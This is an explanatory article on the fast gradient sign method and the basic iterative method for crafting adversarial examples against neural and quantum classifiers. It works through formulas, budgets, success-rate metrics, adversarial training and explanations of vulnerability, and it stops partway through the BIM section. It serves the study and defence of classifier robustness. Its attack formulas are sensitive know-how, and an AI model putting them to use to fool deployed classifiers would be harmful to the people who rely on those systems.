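# The fast gradient sign method and the basic iterative method as attacks on neural and quantum classifiers

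## Classifiers, input gradients and perturbation budgets

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and the basic iterative method (BIM) make adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a classifier gives them the wrong label. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google proposed FGSM in 2014, and Alexey Kurakin and colleagues extended it to BIM two years later. Both methods use the direction in which a small change to the input raises the classifier's error. FGSM takes one step in that direction, while BIM takes several smaller ones. Researchers first tried them on neural networks that classify photographs and handwritten digits, and later on classifiers used in physics and classifiers that run on quantum computers.

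### What an attack computes

A classifier is a function that takes an input x, such as a list of pixel brightnesses, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. A neural network usually computes a probability for each label and returns the most probable one. The probabilities depend on many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is the search for good values for them.

That search needs a measure of how wrong an answer is, which is the job of the loss function. For classification the usual choice is cross-entropy. Lu, Duan and Deng (2020), in *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning*, write it for a single example as

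L = −Σₖ aₖ log gₖ

where gₖ is the probability that the classifier gives to label k, and aₖ is 1 for the true label and 0 for all the others. Every term but one vanishes, so the loss is simply minus the logarithm of the probability on the true label. A probability of 0.9 there gives a loss of 0.105 (with natural logarithms), and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.303.

The gradient of a function is the list of its partial derivatives. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights θ, with the data held fixed. Each step replaces θ by θ − γ∇L, where γ is a small learning rate and L is the loss averaged over many examples. Li and Deng (2021) describe this scheme for both classical and quantum models in *Recent advances for quantum classifiers*. An attack instead holds the weights fixed, computes the gradient of the loss on one example with respect to the input, and changes the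 input to increase the loss.

A linear classifier with two labels shows the difference between the two gradients. It computes z = w·x + b from an image x and gives the true label the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is −(1 − p)x, a scaled copy of the image, while the gradient with respect to the input is −(1 − p)w, a scaled copy of the weights. An attacker can therefore raise the loss by darkening pixels that have positive weights and brightening those that have negative weights. The factor 1 − p becomes tiny when the classifier is nearly certain of the true label, but it doesn't change the signs of the gradient, so a method that uses only the signs is unaffected unless the computer rounds the gradient to zero.

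Lu and colleagues state the attacker's problem as

maximise L(h(x + δ; θ), y) over all δ in Δ

where h is the trained classifier, y the true label, δ the perturbation and Δ a small set of permitted perturbations. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, pose the same problem beside a sister version, in which the attacker looks for the smallest δ that changes the label. They add that an exact solution of either is usually out of reach, so practical attacks approximate one. This has a consequence for every robustness figure that comes from an attack: where the attack fails, a successful perturbation may still exist, and the measured accuracy is an upper bound on the accuracy that a perfect attacker would leave.

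Raising the loss does not always change the predicted label, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) points out in its account of FGSM. With ten labels, a loss below log 2 (0.693) means that the true label has more than half the probability, so the classifier still predicts it. A loss above log 10 (2.303) means that the true label has less than a tenth of the probability, so the classifier predicts another label. Between these values, the prediction depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other nine labels.

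### Norms and the size of a perturbation

The permitted set Δ is nearly always defined by a limit on the size of δ. That size depends on the norm, the rule for measuring a vector's length. The max norm (written ℓ∞) is the largest absolute change to any single component. The Euclidean norm (ℓ₂) is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that under a max-norm limit of ε, the attacker cannot change any pixel by more than ε. The attacker can still change any number of pixels.

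FGSM uses that freedom to the full. It moves each of the D components by ε, up or down, so the perturbation has Euclidean length

√(ε² + ε² + … + ε²) = ε√D

An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with brightnesses between 0 and 1. Changing every pixel by ε = 0.1 gives a perturbation of length 0.1 × 28 = 2.8. A small colour photograph from the CIFAR-10 collection has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 components, and at the common budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) the length is 1.74. These lengths are upper limits because the attack has to keep every pixel inside the valid range. Most of an MNIST image is black and cannot go any darker, so the real length may be well below 2.8.

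The two norms permit different attacks even when the maximum Euclidean length is the same. With a Euclidean limit of 2.8, an attacker could turn seven black pixels completely white (length √7, about 2.65) and leave the other 777 unchanged. Under a max-norm limit of 0.1, no pixel can change that much. The budget also depends on the scale of the input, so a budget of 8 on brightnesses from 0 to 255 is equivalent to about 0.031 on brightnesses from 0 to 1.

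The effect of a given ε also depends on the data. Carlini and colleagues observe that people can often still read an MNIST digit under noise of 0.3, while noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. A limit of 0.5 is too large to be useful, because the attacker can turn any image uniform grey and no classifier can then do better than guess. They concede that norm limits match real threats poorly, but defend the convention because it is precise and because a classifier that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers.

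### Budget, step size and iterations

FGSM has one setting, ε, while BIM has three: the total budget ε, the step size α by which each component moves in one iteration, and the number of iterations n. Papers often conflate these three. After every step, BIM clips any component that has moved more than ε from its original value back to that limit, so the final change in any component is at most the smaller of nα and ε.

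If a paper reports BIM with a budget of ε = 0.3, a step size of α = 0.01 and n = 10 steps, the attack can change the input by at most 0.1, so its effective budget is 0.1. The opposite mistake is to compare FGSM with a budget of 0.1 to BIM with a step size of 0.1. With no tighter limit on the total, three such steps allow BIM three times the change allowed to FGSM, so a higher success rate is weak evidence that iterating helps.

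According to the supplement to the conference version of *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Dong and colleagues set the step size α to 0.15ε for most experiments and, when they varied the budget ε, ran BIM for 20 iterations with full knowledge of the model and for 10 in transfer attacks. At that step size, seven steps in a constant direction are enough to reach the edge of the budget. The other 13 steps of the 20-iteration attack let it change direction as the gradient changes.

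Carlini and colleagues give a rule of thumb that the number of iterations an attack needs is proportional to the perturbation budget and inversely proportional to the step size. They say that on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, attacks with full knowledge of the model and a budget of 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations at a step size of 1 (presumably one brightness level out of 255). To check, they suggest doubling the number of iterations. If the success rate rises, the attack had not converged. They also ask authors to report all the settings and how they chose them, since a different choice can change the success rate by an order of magnitude.

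Dong and colleagues tested 16 models, most of them with some defence, and found that which of two defences looked more robust against the same attack could change with the perturbation budget or the number of iterations. They therefore plotted accuracy as a curve against each. If one model's accuracy falls to zero after 10 iterations and another's after 100, both have zero accuracy at 100 iterations, so reporting only that figure would hide the extra work needed to attack the second model.

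### Threat models

A threat model specifies the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) distinguishes evasion, in which the attacker alters the inputs to a trained model, from poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with the model's training. FGSM and BIM are evasion attacks, and the perturbation budget specifies the attacker's capabilities.

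In an untargeted attack, the attacker raises the loss computed for the true label, and any wrong label counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label and lowers the loss computed for that label instead. With only two labels, the aims are the same because there is only one wrong label.

The attacker's knowledge of the model makes the larger difference. For FGSM and BIM, a white-box attacker knows the model's structure, weights and loss, and can compute the input gradient directly. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, which are either probabilities or labels alone. This attacker can't compute the gradient, but can estimate it from many queries if the model returns probabilities. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead trains a substitute model, uses full knowledge of it to make adversarial examples, and submits them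 to the target. This often works because examples that cause errors in one model tend to cause errors in others trained for the same task. NIST uses "gray-box" for the cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters.

Most experiments with FGSM and BIM assume a white-box attacker, who knows everything about the model. This is a generous assumption, since real attacks can be much simpler. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without optimising anything. The argument for assuming a white-box attacker is that a model that withstands this worst case also withstands attackers who know less. Carlini and colleagues stress that the converse does not hold. They also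 appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret.

### Accuracy under attack and attack success rate

Most results are reported as accuracy under attack or attack success rate. Accuracy under attack is the share of all attacked test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly. Attack success rate, as Dong and colleagues define it for untargeted attacks, is the share of inputs that the classifier mislabels after the attack, counting only inputs it labelled correctly before. Some authors use different denominators.

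Suppose a classifier labels eight of ten images correctly before an attack. The attack makes it mislabel six of those eight, and the two images it had already mislabeled remain mislabeled.

| Counting rule | Sum | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Still correct, out of all images (accuracy under attack) | 2/10 | 20% |
| Flipped, out of those correct before (attack success rate) | 6/8 | 75% |
| Flipped, out of all images | 6/10 | 60% |
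| Wrong after the attack, out of all images | 8/10 | 80% |

One experiment thus yields a "success rate" of 60, 75 or 80 per cent. The last rule is the most misleading, because an attack that did nothing would score 20 per cent under it, and a less accurate classifier would make that score higher. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the original input must have been classified correctly, and that some count any change of label as a success. Dong and colleagues also use different denominators in their own definitions, dividing by all the images for targeted attacks.

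A reader who knows the accuracy before the attack can convert between success rate and accuracy under attack. If the images that the model already misclassifies stay misclassified, accuracy under attack equals the initial accuracy times one minus the success rate, which in the ten-image example is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. Wiyatno and colleagues remark, in connection with another attack, that perturbing a misclassified image might correct it. If that happened to one of the ten images, accuracy under attack would rise to 30 per cent and the success rate would stay at 75 per cent.

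### Quantum classifiers, encodings and fidelity

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. Its state is c₀|0⟩ + c₁|1⟩, where the amplitudes c₀ and c₁ are complex numbers with |c₀|² + |c₁|² = 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |c₀|² and 1 with probability |c₁|². The state of n qubits is a vector of 2ⁿ amplitudes with Euclidean length 1. Quantum gates transform this vector without changing its length.

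A variational quantum classifier is a circuit of such gates, some with adjustable rotation angles in place of weights. The operator encodes an input as a quantum state, runs the circuit and measures one or more output qubits. A single run gives only a 0 or a 1 for each qubit, so the operator repeats it many times and averages the results to estimate the expectation value. With two labels, the estimated probabilities of 0 and 1 on one output qubit can go directly into the cross-entropy formula, and a conventional computer adjusts the angles to lower the loss. Li and Deng explain that, for common gates, the derivative of an expectation value with respect to an angle is exactly half the difference between the expectation values with that angle increased and decreased by π/2. On a real device, estimating these values ten times more precisely takes about a hundred times as many measurements.

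There are two common ways to encode classical data in qubits. Amplitude encoding divides the data vector by its norm and uses the resulting components as amplitudes. A 256-pixel image then fits into 8 qubits, and a 784-pixel image, padded with zeros to 1,024 components, fits into 10. Angle encoding, which Lu and colleagues call qubit encoding, rescales each component x to lie between 0 and π/2 and encodes it in its own qubit as cos(x)|0⟩ + sin(x)|1⟩. This takes a far simpler circuit, but a 784-pixel image needs 784 qubits.

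How large a perturbation budget is relative to the data depends on the encoding. Amplitude encoding represents the data as a unit vector. With 256 components, a typical component is 1/16, or 0.0625, so a sign step of 0.1 is larger than a typical component, and its Euclidean length of 1.6 exceeds the data vector's length of 1. Amplitude encoding also discards overall brightness, so multiplying every pixel by the same factor leaves the quantum state unchanged.

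Papers on quantum classifiers therefore often report fidelity, F = |⟨ψ|φ⟩|², which measures the overlap between the original state ψ and the altered state φ. It is 1 for identical states and 0 for states that a measurement can tell apart with certainty. Under amplitude encoding, a sign step of size ε at right angles to a data vector with D components gives F = 1/(1 + ε²D) after rescaling to length 1. For 256 components, F is 0.975 at ε = 0.01 and 0.28 at ε = 0.1. Under angle encoding, changing every component by ε radians gives F = (cos ε)²ᴰ, which at ε = 0.1 is 0.92 for 8 components and 0.08 for 256.

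An attacker may also change the quantum state directly, after the encoding. In their survey *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning*, Razavi-Far, Meymani and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from a change to the classical data, which is limited by a norm as before. For a direct change to the state, one common limit is a fidelity of at least 1 − ε with the original state, where ε is the permitted loss of overlap, not a limit on the change to each pixel.

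## The fast gradient sign method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples for deep networks in 2013. They found them by running a general-purpose optimiser on each image, which was too slow to repeat throughout training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the optimiser with a formula that needs a single gradient. They argued that this crude method works because deep networks are too linear, whereas earlier speculation had blamed adversarial examples on the networks' extreme non-linearity.

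### Derivation and a worked example

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input x. For a small perturbation δ, the loss is approximately linear:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker wants to make the right-hand side as large as possible without moving any component by more than ε. Each term contains only its own δᵢ, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. Where gᵢ is positive the best choice is +ε, and where it is negative the best choice is −ε. Together these choices give the fast gradient sign method:

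x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The predicted rise in the loss is ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), or ε times the ℓ₁ norm of the gradient g. Computing g takes one backward pass through the network, about as much computation as one training step on the same image.

Suppose a linear classifier has weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and bias b = −0.3, and labels an input positive if its score w·x + b is above zero. The input x = (0.4, 0.3, 0.2), whose true label is positive, has a score of 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.30. The loss rises as the score falls, so FGSM with ε = 0.1 lowers the two components with positive weights and raises the other, which gives x′ = (0.3, 0.4, 0.1). The new score is 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.05 − 0.3 = −0.05, so the label flips. The score has fallen by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35. None of the other seven ways to move all three components up or down by 0.1 flips the label, because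 the best of them lowers the score by only 0.25.

With n weights of average absolute size m, the score falls by εmn. The max norm of the perturbation stays at ε as n grows, so many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the score. Goodfellow and colleagues call this "accidental steganography" because the classifier responds to a faint pattern that lines up with its weights, even though the rest of the image is far stronger. If each component instead moves up or down by ε at random, most of the contributions cancel, and for weights of equal size the score typically changes by about εm√n. On a 784-pixel MNIST digit, FGSM therefore moves the score 28 times as far as random noise typically does.

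For logistic regression, the linear classifier with a cross-entropy loss, FGSM finds exactly the perturbation in the permitted box that raises the loss most. The loss depends on the input only through the score and always rises when the score falls, so the perturbation that lowers the score most also raises the loss most. Because the loss is curved, the size of the increase differs from the linear formula's prediction. In the example, the formula predicts a rise of 0.149, but the loss rises by 0.164, from 0.554 to 0.718. This isn't guaranteed to be the largest possible increase for a deep network, because the sign of each gᵢ holds at x, and a pixel change that would raise the loss there may lower it once the other pixels have changed.

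### Targeted and raw-gradient forms

To push the input towards a chosen label t, the attacker steps down the loss computed for t. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the formula as

x′ = x − ε sign(∇ₓL(x, t))

Another variant adds a multiple of the gradient without taking its sign. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) calls this the Fast Gradient Value method and notes that it puts no limit on individual pixels. Dividing the gradient by its Euclidean length and multiplying by ε gives the step that most increases the loss, to first order, under a Euclidean limit of ε. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) state in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that, to first order, an attack raises the loss by ε times the gradient's Euclidean length under a Euclidean limit, and by ε times its ℓ₁ norm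 under a max-norm limit.

For the three-weight classifier, the choice of norm determines which step lowers the score more. The sign step above has Euclidean length 0.1 × √3 = 0.173. A step of the same length along the gradient lowers the score by 0.397, compared with 0.35 for the sign step, but it moves the first component by 0.151, which exceeds the max-norm limit of 0.1. Scaled down to meet that limit, the gradient step becomes (−0.1, +0.05, −0.025) and lowers the score by only 0.2625, to 0.0375, which leaves the label unchanged.

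The raw gradient shrinks as the classifier becomes more certain of the true label, so multiplying it by a constant does not fix the size of the perturbation. If the example classifier gave the true label a probability of 0.999, a multiplier of 0.1 would move the first component by only 0.0002. The two forms have been confused in print, so readers need to check which one a paper used. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) omit the sign function from the formula for the fast gradient sign method, presumably by mistake, in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, which documents a software library of attacks. The library also makes clipping to the valid pixel range optional, so two experiments with the same ε can differ. Papernot and colleagues ask users to report the library version and the data preprocessing as well as the attack settings.

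Goodfellow and colleagues added a multiple of the gradient of a target label's probability to images of random noise, and tested whether a CIFAR-10 network would then assign them the target label. One such step succeeded every time for frogs and trucks, 24.7% of the time for airplanes, and 75.3% of the time on average over the ten labels. The result for frogs is unremarkable, because the network gave some label a probability above one half on 93.4% of unmodified noise images, and about half of those labels were "frog". It never labelled unmodified noise a truck or an airplane, so the successes for those two labels were due to the step.

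### The 2014 experiments

Most of the experiments used MNIST with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25. The classifiers ranged from linear models to maxout networks, which are deep networks in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Softmax regression extends logistic regression to more than two labels. A radial basis function (RBF) network responds strongly only to inputs near a stored centre, which makes it far from linear. The MP-DBM is a generative model trained to represent the images as well as label them.

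| Data | Classifier | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3s and 7s only | Logistic regression | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| MNIST | Softmax regression | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST | Maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| MNIST | Average of 12 maxout networks | 0.25 | 91.1% | not given |
| MNIST | MP-DBM | 0.25 | 97.5% | not given |
| MNIST | Shallow RBF network | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
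| CIFAR-10, preprocessed | Convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

These error rates are 100% minus accuracy under attack, so they include images that the model misclassified before the attack. Such images add little to the rates of the better MNIST models. Logistic regression had an error of 1.6% on unaltered 3s and 7s, and the MP-DBM had 0.88% on all ten digits. The linear models, for which the sign step is optimal or close to it, fail almost completely. The maxout network still labels about a tenth of the images correctly. It could be slightly more robust, or the single step could have missed perturbations that would have worked.

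The MNIST budget of 0.25 is large, at about 64 of 255 brightness levels. Goodfellow and colleagues introduce the max norm by arguing that a classifier should ignore changes too small for an 8-bit image to record, but that argument applies only to much smaller changes. They justify the MNIST budget by noting that the pixels are nearly all ink or no ink and that people can still read the altered digits. A classifier, they argue, should therefore tolerate changes of up to 0.25 in either direction.

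The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 applies to preprocessed data with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, not to raw pixels, so each component moved by about a fifth of a standard deviation. If the preprocessing only rescaled the pixels, and raw values on a scale from 0 to 1 have a standard deviation of about 0.2 (the figure Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use in their normalisation), the step was about 0.04, or ten brightness levels. If the preprocessing also mixed pixels together, the step has no single per-pixel equivalent. Either way, the 87.15% isn't directly comparable with later results at 8/255, because the perturbations differ as well as the models.

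The 2014 evidence for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, is a demonstration on one picture, which gives no success rate. GoogLeNet, Google's image classifier, recognised a panda in the original and labelled it a gibbon after an FGSM step with ε = 0.007. That step corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers, and it is invisible to the eye. Kurakin and colleagues later measured a success rate, which *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports as an error of around 63–69% for perturbations of 2 to 32 brightness levels. A perturbation sixteen times as large therefore raised the error by at most a few percentage points, as one would expect if the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to the loss far away from it, a problem that BIM addresses by taking smaller steps.

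### Training on FGSM examples

Since FGSM costs so little, Goodfellow and colleagues could attack every training image as the network learned. They minimised

0.5 L(x, y) + 0.5 L(x + ε sign(∇ₓL(x, y)), y)

and recomputed the perturbations against the current weights throughout. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, this adversarial training cut a maxout network's error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. The trained network had 1,600 units per layer, where the original had 240, so the two figures may not come from networks of equal size. It also did better on unaltered digits. Without adversarial training the large network had an error of 1.14%, and with it the average over five runs was 0.782%.

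"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also reports two control experiments that replaced adversarial training with training on random noise. One network trained on images with +ε or −ε added to each pixel at random, and the other on images with noise drawn uniformly from the range between. Their error rates under FGSM were 86.2% and 90.4%, about the same as with no defence, which suggests that adversarial training does not help merely by exposing the network to perturbed images. Noise with a mean of zero does not change the dot product of a weight vector and the input on average, so it rarely perturbs an image in a direction to which the network is vulnerable.

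The 17.9% error rate measures resistance to only one attack. FGSM examples made on the original network produced a slightly higher error, 19.6%, on the adversarially trained one, although a white-box attacker, who has full knowledge of the trained network, should do at least as well. The white-box attack evidently missed some perturbations that would have worked, and iterative attacks later broke networks trained in this way. When the adversarially trained network made a mistake, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

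Training logistic regression only on attacked examples changes the loss to log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − s)), where s is the score in favour of the true label and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The loss becomes small only when s is well above ε‖w‖₁, which is 0.35 in the worked example. Ordinary ℓ₁ weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss, looks similar but keeps shrinking the weights even when every score is high. On the first layer of a maxout network, even a decay coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth of ε, was too strong and left training error above 5%. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extend the comparison to deep networks, showing that, to first order, training on equal parts of clean and FGSM examples is the same as adding ε/2 times the ℓ₁ norm of the input gradient to the loss.

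### Is linearity the cause?

Goodfellow and colleagues had evidence for their linearity explanation beyond the attack's success. They moved an MNIST digit along its FGSM direction and plotted the network's ten outputs before conversion to probabilities. The outputs were visibly piecewise linear in ε, and the wrong labels persisted over wide ranges of ε. Linearity could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models, since networks that all resemble the linear classifier for the same data should make the same mistakes. When a maxout network and softmax regression both mislabelled an example made on the maxout network, they agreed on the wrong label 84.6% of the time. The RBF network agreed with the maxout network in 54.3% of such cases, still far more than unrelated errors would give.

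Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, disputed the argument that high dimension makes linear classifiers vulnerable. The change εmn grows with the number of pixels, but so does the score w·x, so their ratio need not change. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. Getting the classifier to mislabel 99% of the digits took a perturbation of Euclidean length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Dividing these lengths by the square root of the number of pixels gives 0.164 and 0.155, so the change needed per pixel was almost the same even with about fifty times as many pixels.

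They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and weights the right half evenly, so an attacker has to change each pixel in the right half by 0.5, turning it mid-grey, before the label flips. They argue that adversarial examples arise when the boundary between classes tilts until it lies close to the data. This can happen without loss of accuracy if the boundary tilts along directions in which the data hardly vary.

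The disagreement over dimension is about how w·x grows with the number of pixels. If the weights match a pattern in the image, each extra pixel adds to both the score and the perturbation's effect on it. If they are random relative to the image, the contributions to the score largely cancel while the perturbation's effect still adds up. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues start from the second case because networks begin training with random weights, whose typical size of 1/√n is chosen to keep signals at a steady scale from layer to layer. Putting m = 1/√n into εmn gives ε√n, so vulnerability should grow with the square root of the dimension, more slowly than the 2014 argument implied. They proved this for a wide class of untrained deep networks, then tested trained ones on CIFAR-10 images enlarged from 32 to as many as 256 pixels a side by copying pixels. The gradient's ℓ₁ norm grew with √n and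 vulnerability rose, while accuracy on clean images stayed the same.

The CIFAR-10 result seems to contradict the MNIST experiment, but the two differ in how tightly training constrained the weights. Strong adversarial training removed the dependence on dimension in the CIFAR-10 networks. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier was already fairly constrained, since they say that a looser setting would have improved on its 2.7% error. High dimension therefore seems to give the attacker an advantage that training can remove.

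Proofs for random networks support the 2014 mechanism directly. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) considers a network of fixed depth with random weights and an input of length √d, where d is the input dimension. With high probability, the network's output is at most a constant, the length of its gradient is at least a constant, and the gradient barely changes in a large region around the input. A step of constant length along the gradient therefore flips the sign of the output, and that step is tiny compared with the input's length. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves a similar result for random convolutional networks with smooth activation functions, where one gradient step succeeds with probability at least 0.95. Both results use the raw gradient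 and Euclidean distance, and neither covers trained networks. *Feature Averaging* (2024) comes closer to trained networks by proving that, in a theoretical setting, gradient descent leads a network to fragile features and approximately linear behaviour even though more robust features are available.

The hardest evidence for the linearity explanation to absorb comes from networks that resist attack, because they turn out to be more linear than ordinary ones. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found that adversarial training sharply reduces the curvature of the loss around the data. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured departure from linearity as the largest gap, within the budget, between the true loss and its linear approximation. They call this gap γ.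 For CIFAR-10 networks trained against PGD with four or more steps it was of the order of 0.1, and with one or two steps it was of the order of 10. They also prove that

|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |g·δ| + γ

for every permitted δ. A network is safe if both terms on the right are small, and a linear function with a gentle slope meets that condition. Goodfellow and colleagues had expected robust models to need more non-linearity. Qin and colleagues penalised it instead, along with the slope, and reached 47% accuracy under attack on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255. Steep gradients, then, are what make a network vulnerable, and approximate linearity is what lets a single step exploit them.

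Why ordinary training produces such steep gradients remains in dispute. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trace them to the data in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until a standard network gave it a different, randomly chosen label, then relabelled the image to match. Nearly the whole training set then looked mislabelled to a person. A new network trained on it still classified 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. When a fixed rule determined each new label from the old one, so that the visible content pointed to the wrong answer, accuracy was still 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that help to predict labels in real images, and networks that learn the same patterns will be vulnerable to the same adversarial examples.

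Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether such patterns are also useful to models trained without labels. They compared four training methods, three of which use no labels, and scored each set of features by its worst result relative to natural images. On CIFAR-10, the fragile features scored 0.307 and the robust ones 0.791. The result limits the claim but doesn't refute it, because the classifiers FGSM usually attacks are trained on labels.

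Gorton and Lewis (2025) observe that no explanation of adversarial examples is widely accepted. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, they propose that the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. An attacker can then activate many unrelated features slightly, and the overlaps add up to a large false signal in the feature that matters. This is the same arithmetic as εmn, applied to internal features instead of pixels. In small models that represented 100 features with 20 units, more overlap made attacks more damaging, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. In ResNet18, a full-sized image network, they could test only whether adversarial training reduced overlap, and they could measure overlap only indirectly.

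In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of all inputs that a network confidently gives one label. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, this set had about 3,060 effective dimensions out of 3,072, while the natural images of a class had about 10. A set that has nearly as many dimensions as image space is likely to pass close to any given picture, and across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were harder to fool. However, dimension cannot be the whole cause, because Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white classifier gives each label to half of image space, a region of full dimension, yet no small perturbation fools it.

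## The basic iterative method on ImageNet and on photographs

*Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) extended FGSM into BIM, which recomputes the gradient after each small step. The paper then tested whether the attacked images still fooled a classifier after being printed on paper and photographed with a phone.

### The update and the clipping rule

BIM starts at the original image X and repeats a single update:

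X₀ = X

Xₙ₊₁ = Clip{Xₙ + α sign(∇L(Xₙ, y))}

Here y is the true label, and the gradient is the one at the current image Xₙ, not at the original. The Clip function acts on each colour value separately. If a value was v in the original image and is v′ after the step, then

Clip(v′) = min{255, v + ε, max{0, v − ε, v′}}

The inner maximum raises any value that is below 0 or is more than ε below the original. The outer minimum lowers any value that is above 255 or is more than ε above the original. With ε = 16, a value that started at 100 can range from 84 to 116, and one that started at 250 can range from 234 to 255. PGD works in much the same way but usually starts from a random point within ε of the original, as *TabAttackBench* (2025) explains.

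Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1, so each step moved every colour value by one brightness level out of 255. They ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) iterations, which gives 20 at ε = 16, 10 at ε = 8 and 5 at ε = 4. At ε = 2 the rule gives 2.5, which must be rounded to 2 or 3. They chose the rule by judgement, so that the attack could reach the edge of the budget with a manageable amount of computation. The rule leaves few spare steps for a value that changes direction. At ε = 16, a value that moves three steps down and then 17 steps up ends 14 levels above its original value, short of the 16 allowed. Later attacks often use many more iterations. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025) uses 500, with α = 1.2/255 and a budget of 8/255, against the image encoder of a vision-language model.

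The same paper introduced a targeted version, the iterative least-likely class method. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, many of them close relatives, and an untargeted attack may do no more than turn one breed of sled dog into another. To get more striking errors, Kurakin and colleagues took the label t to which the classifier gave the lowest probability on the original image, and stepped towards it:

Xₙ₊₁ = Clip{Xₙ − α sign(∇L(Xₙ, t))}

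The step size, clipping and number of iterations are the same as for BIM.

### How step size changes the outcome

An example with a single input variable x shows what the smaller steps achieve. Let the classifier's margin be

m(x) = 1 − 4x + 3.5x²

where a positive margin means the right label and a negative one means an error. The attack starts at x = 0, where m = 1, and has a budget of 1. The margin is negative only between about x = 0.37 and x = 0.77.

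The slope of m at 0 is −4, so FGSM moves x up by the full budget, to 1. A straight line with that slope would put the margin at −3, but the true margin there is 0.5 and the attack fails. It has jumped over the region of adversarial examples. BIM recomputes the slope, −4 + 7x, after every step, and its path depends on α:

| Step size α | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps | After 4 steps |
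|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | x = 0.1, m = 0.635 | x = 0.2, m = 0.340 | x = 0.3, m = 0.115 | x = 0.4, m = −0.040 |
| 0.25 | x = 0.25, m = 0.219 | x = 0.5, m = −0.125 | x = 0.75, m = −0.031 | x = 0.5, m = −0.125 |
| 0.5 | x = 0.5, m = −0.125 | x = 1, m = 0.5 | x = 0.5, m = −0.125 | x = 1, m = 0.5 |
| 1 | x = 1, m = 0.5 | x = 0, m = 1 | x = 1, m = 0.5 | x = 0, m = 1 |

With α = 0.25 the attack succeeds after two steps. With α = 0.1 it fails after three steps and succeeds after four, so a researcher who stopped at three would wrongly record the input as robust. With α = 0.5 it succeeds, fails and succeeds again, because each step from 0.5 overshoots and the next one returns to it. The result depends on whether the number of iterations is odd or even. Attackers avoid this by keeping the best input found so far or by stopping at the first success. The 2016 update rule includes neither precaution.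 At ε = 2, its step of one brightness level is half the budget, the same proportion as in the third row.

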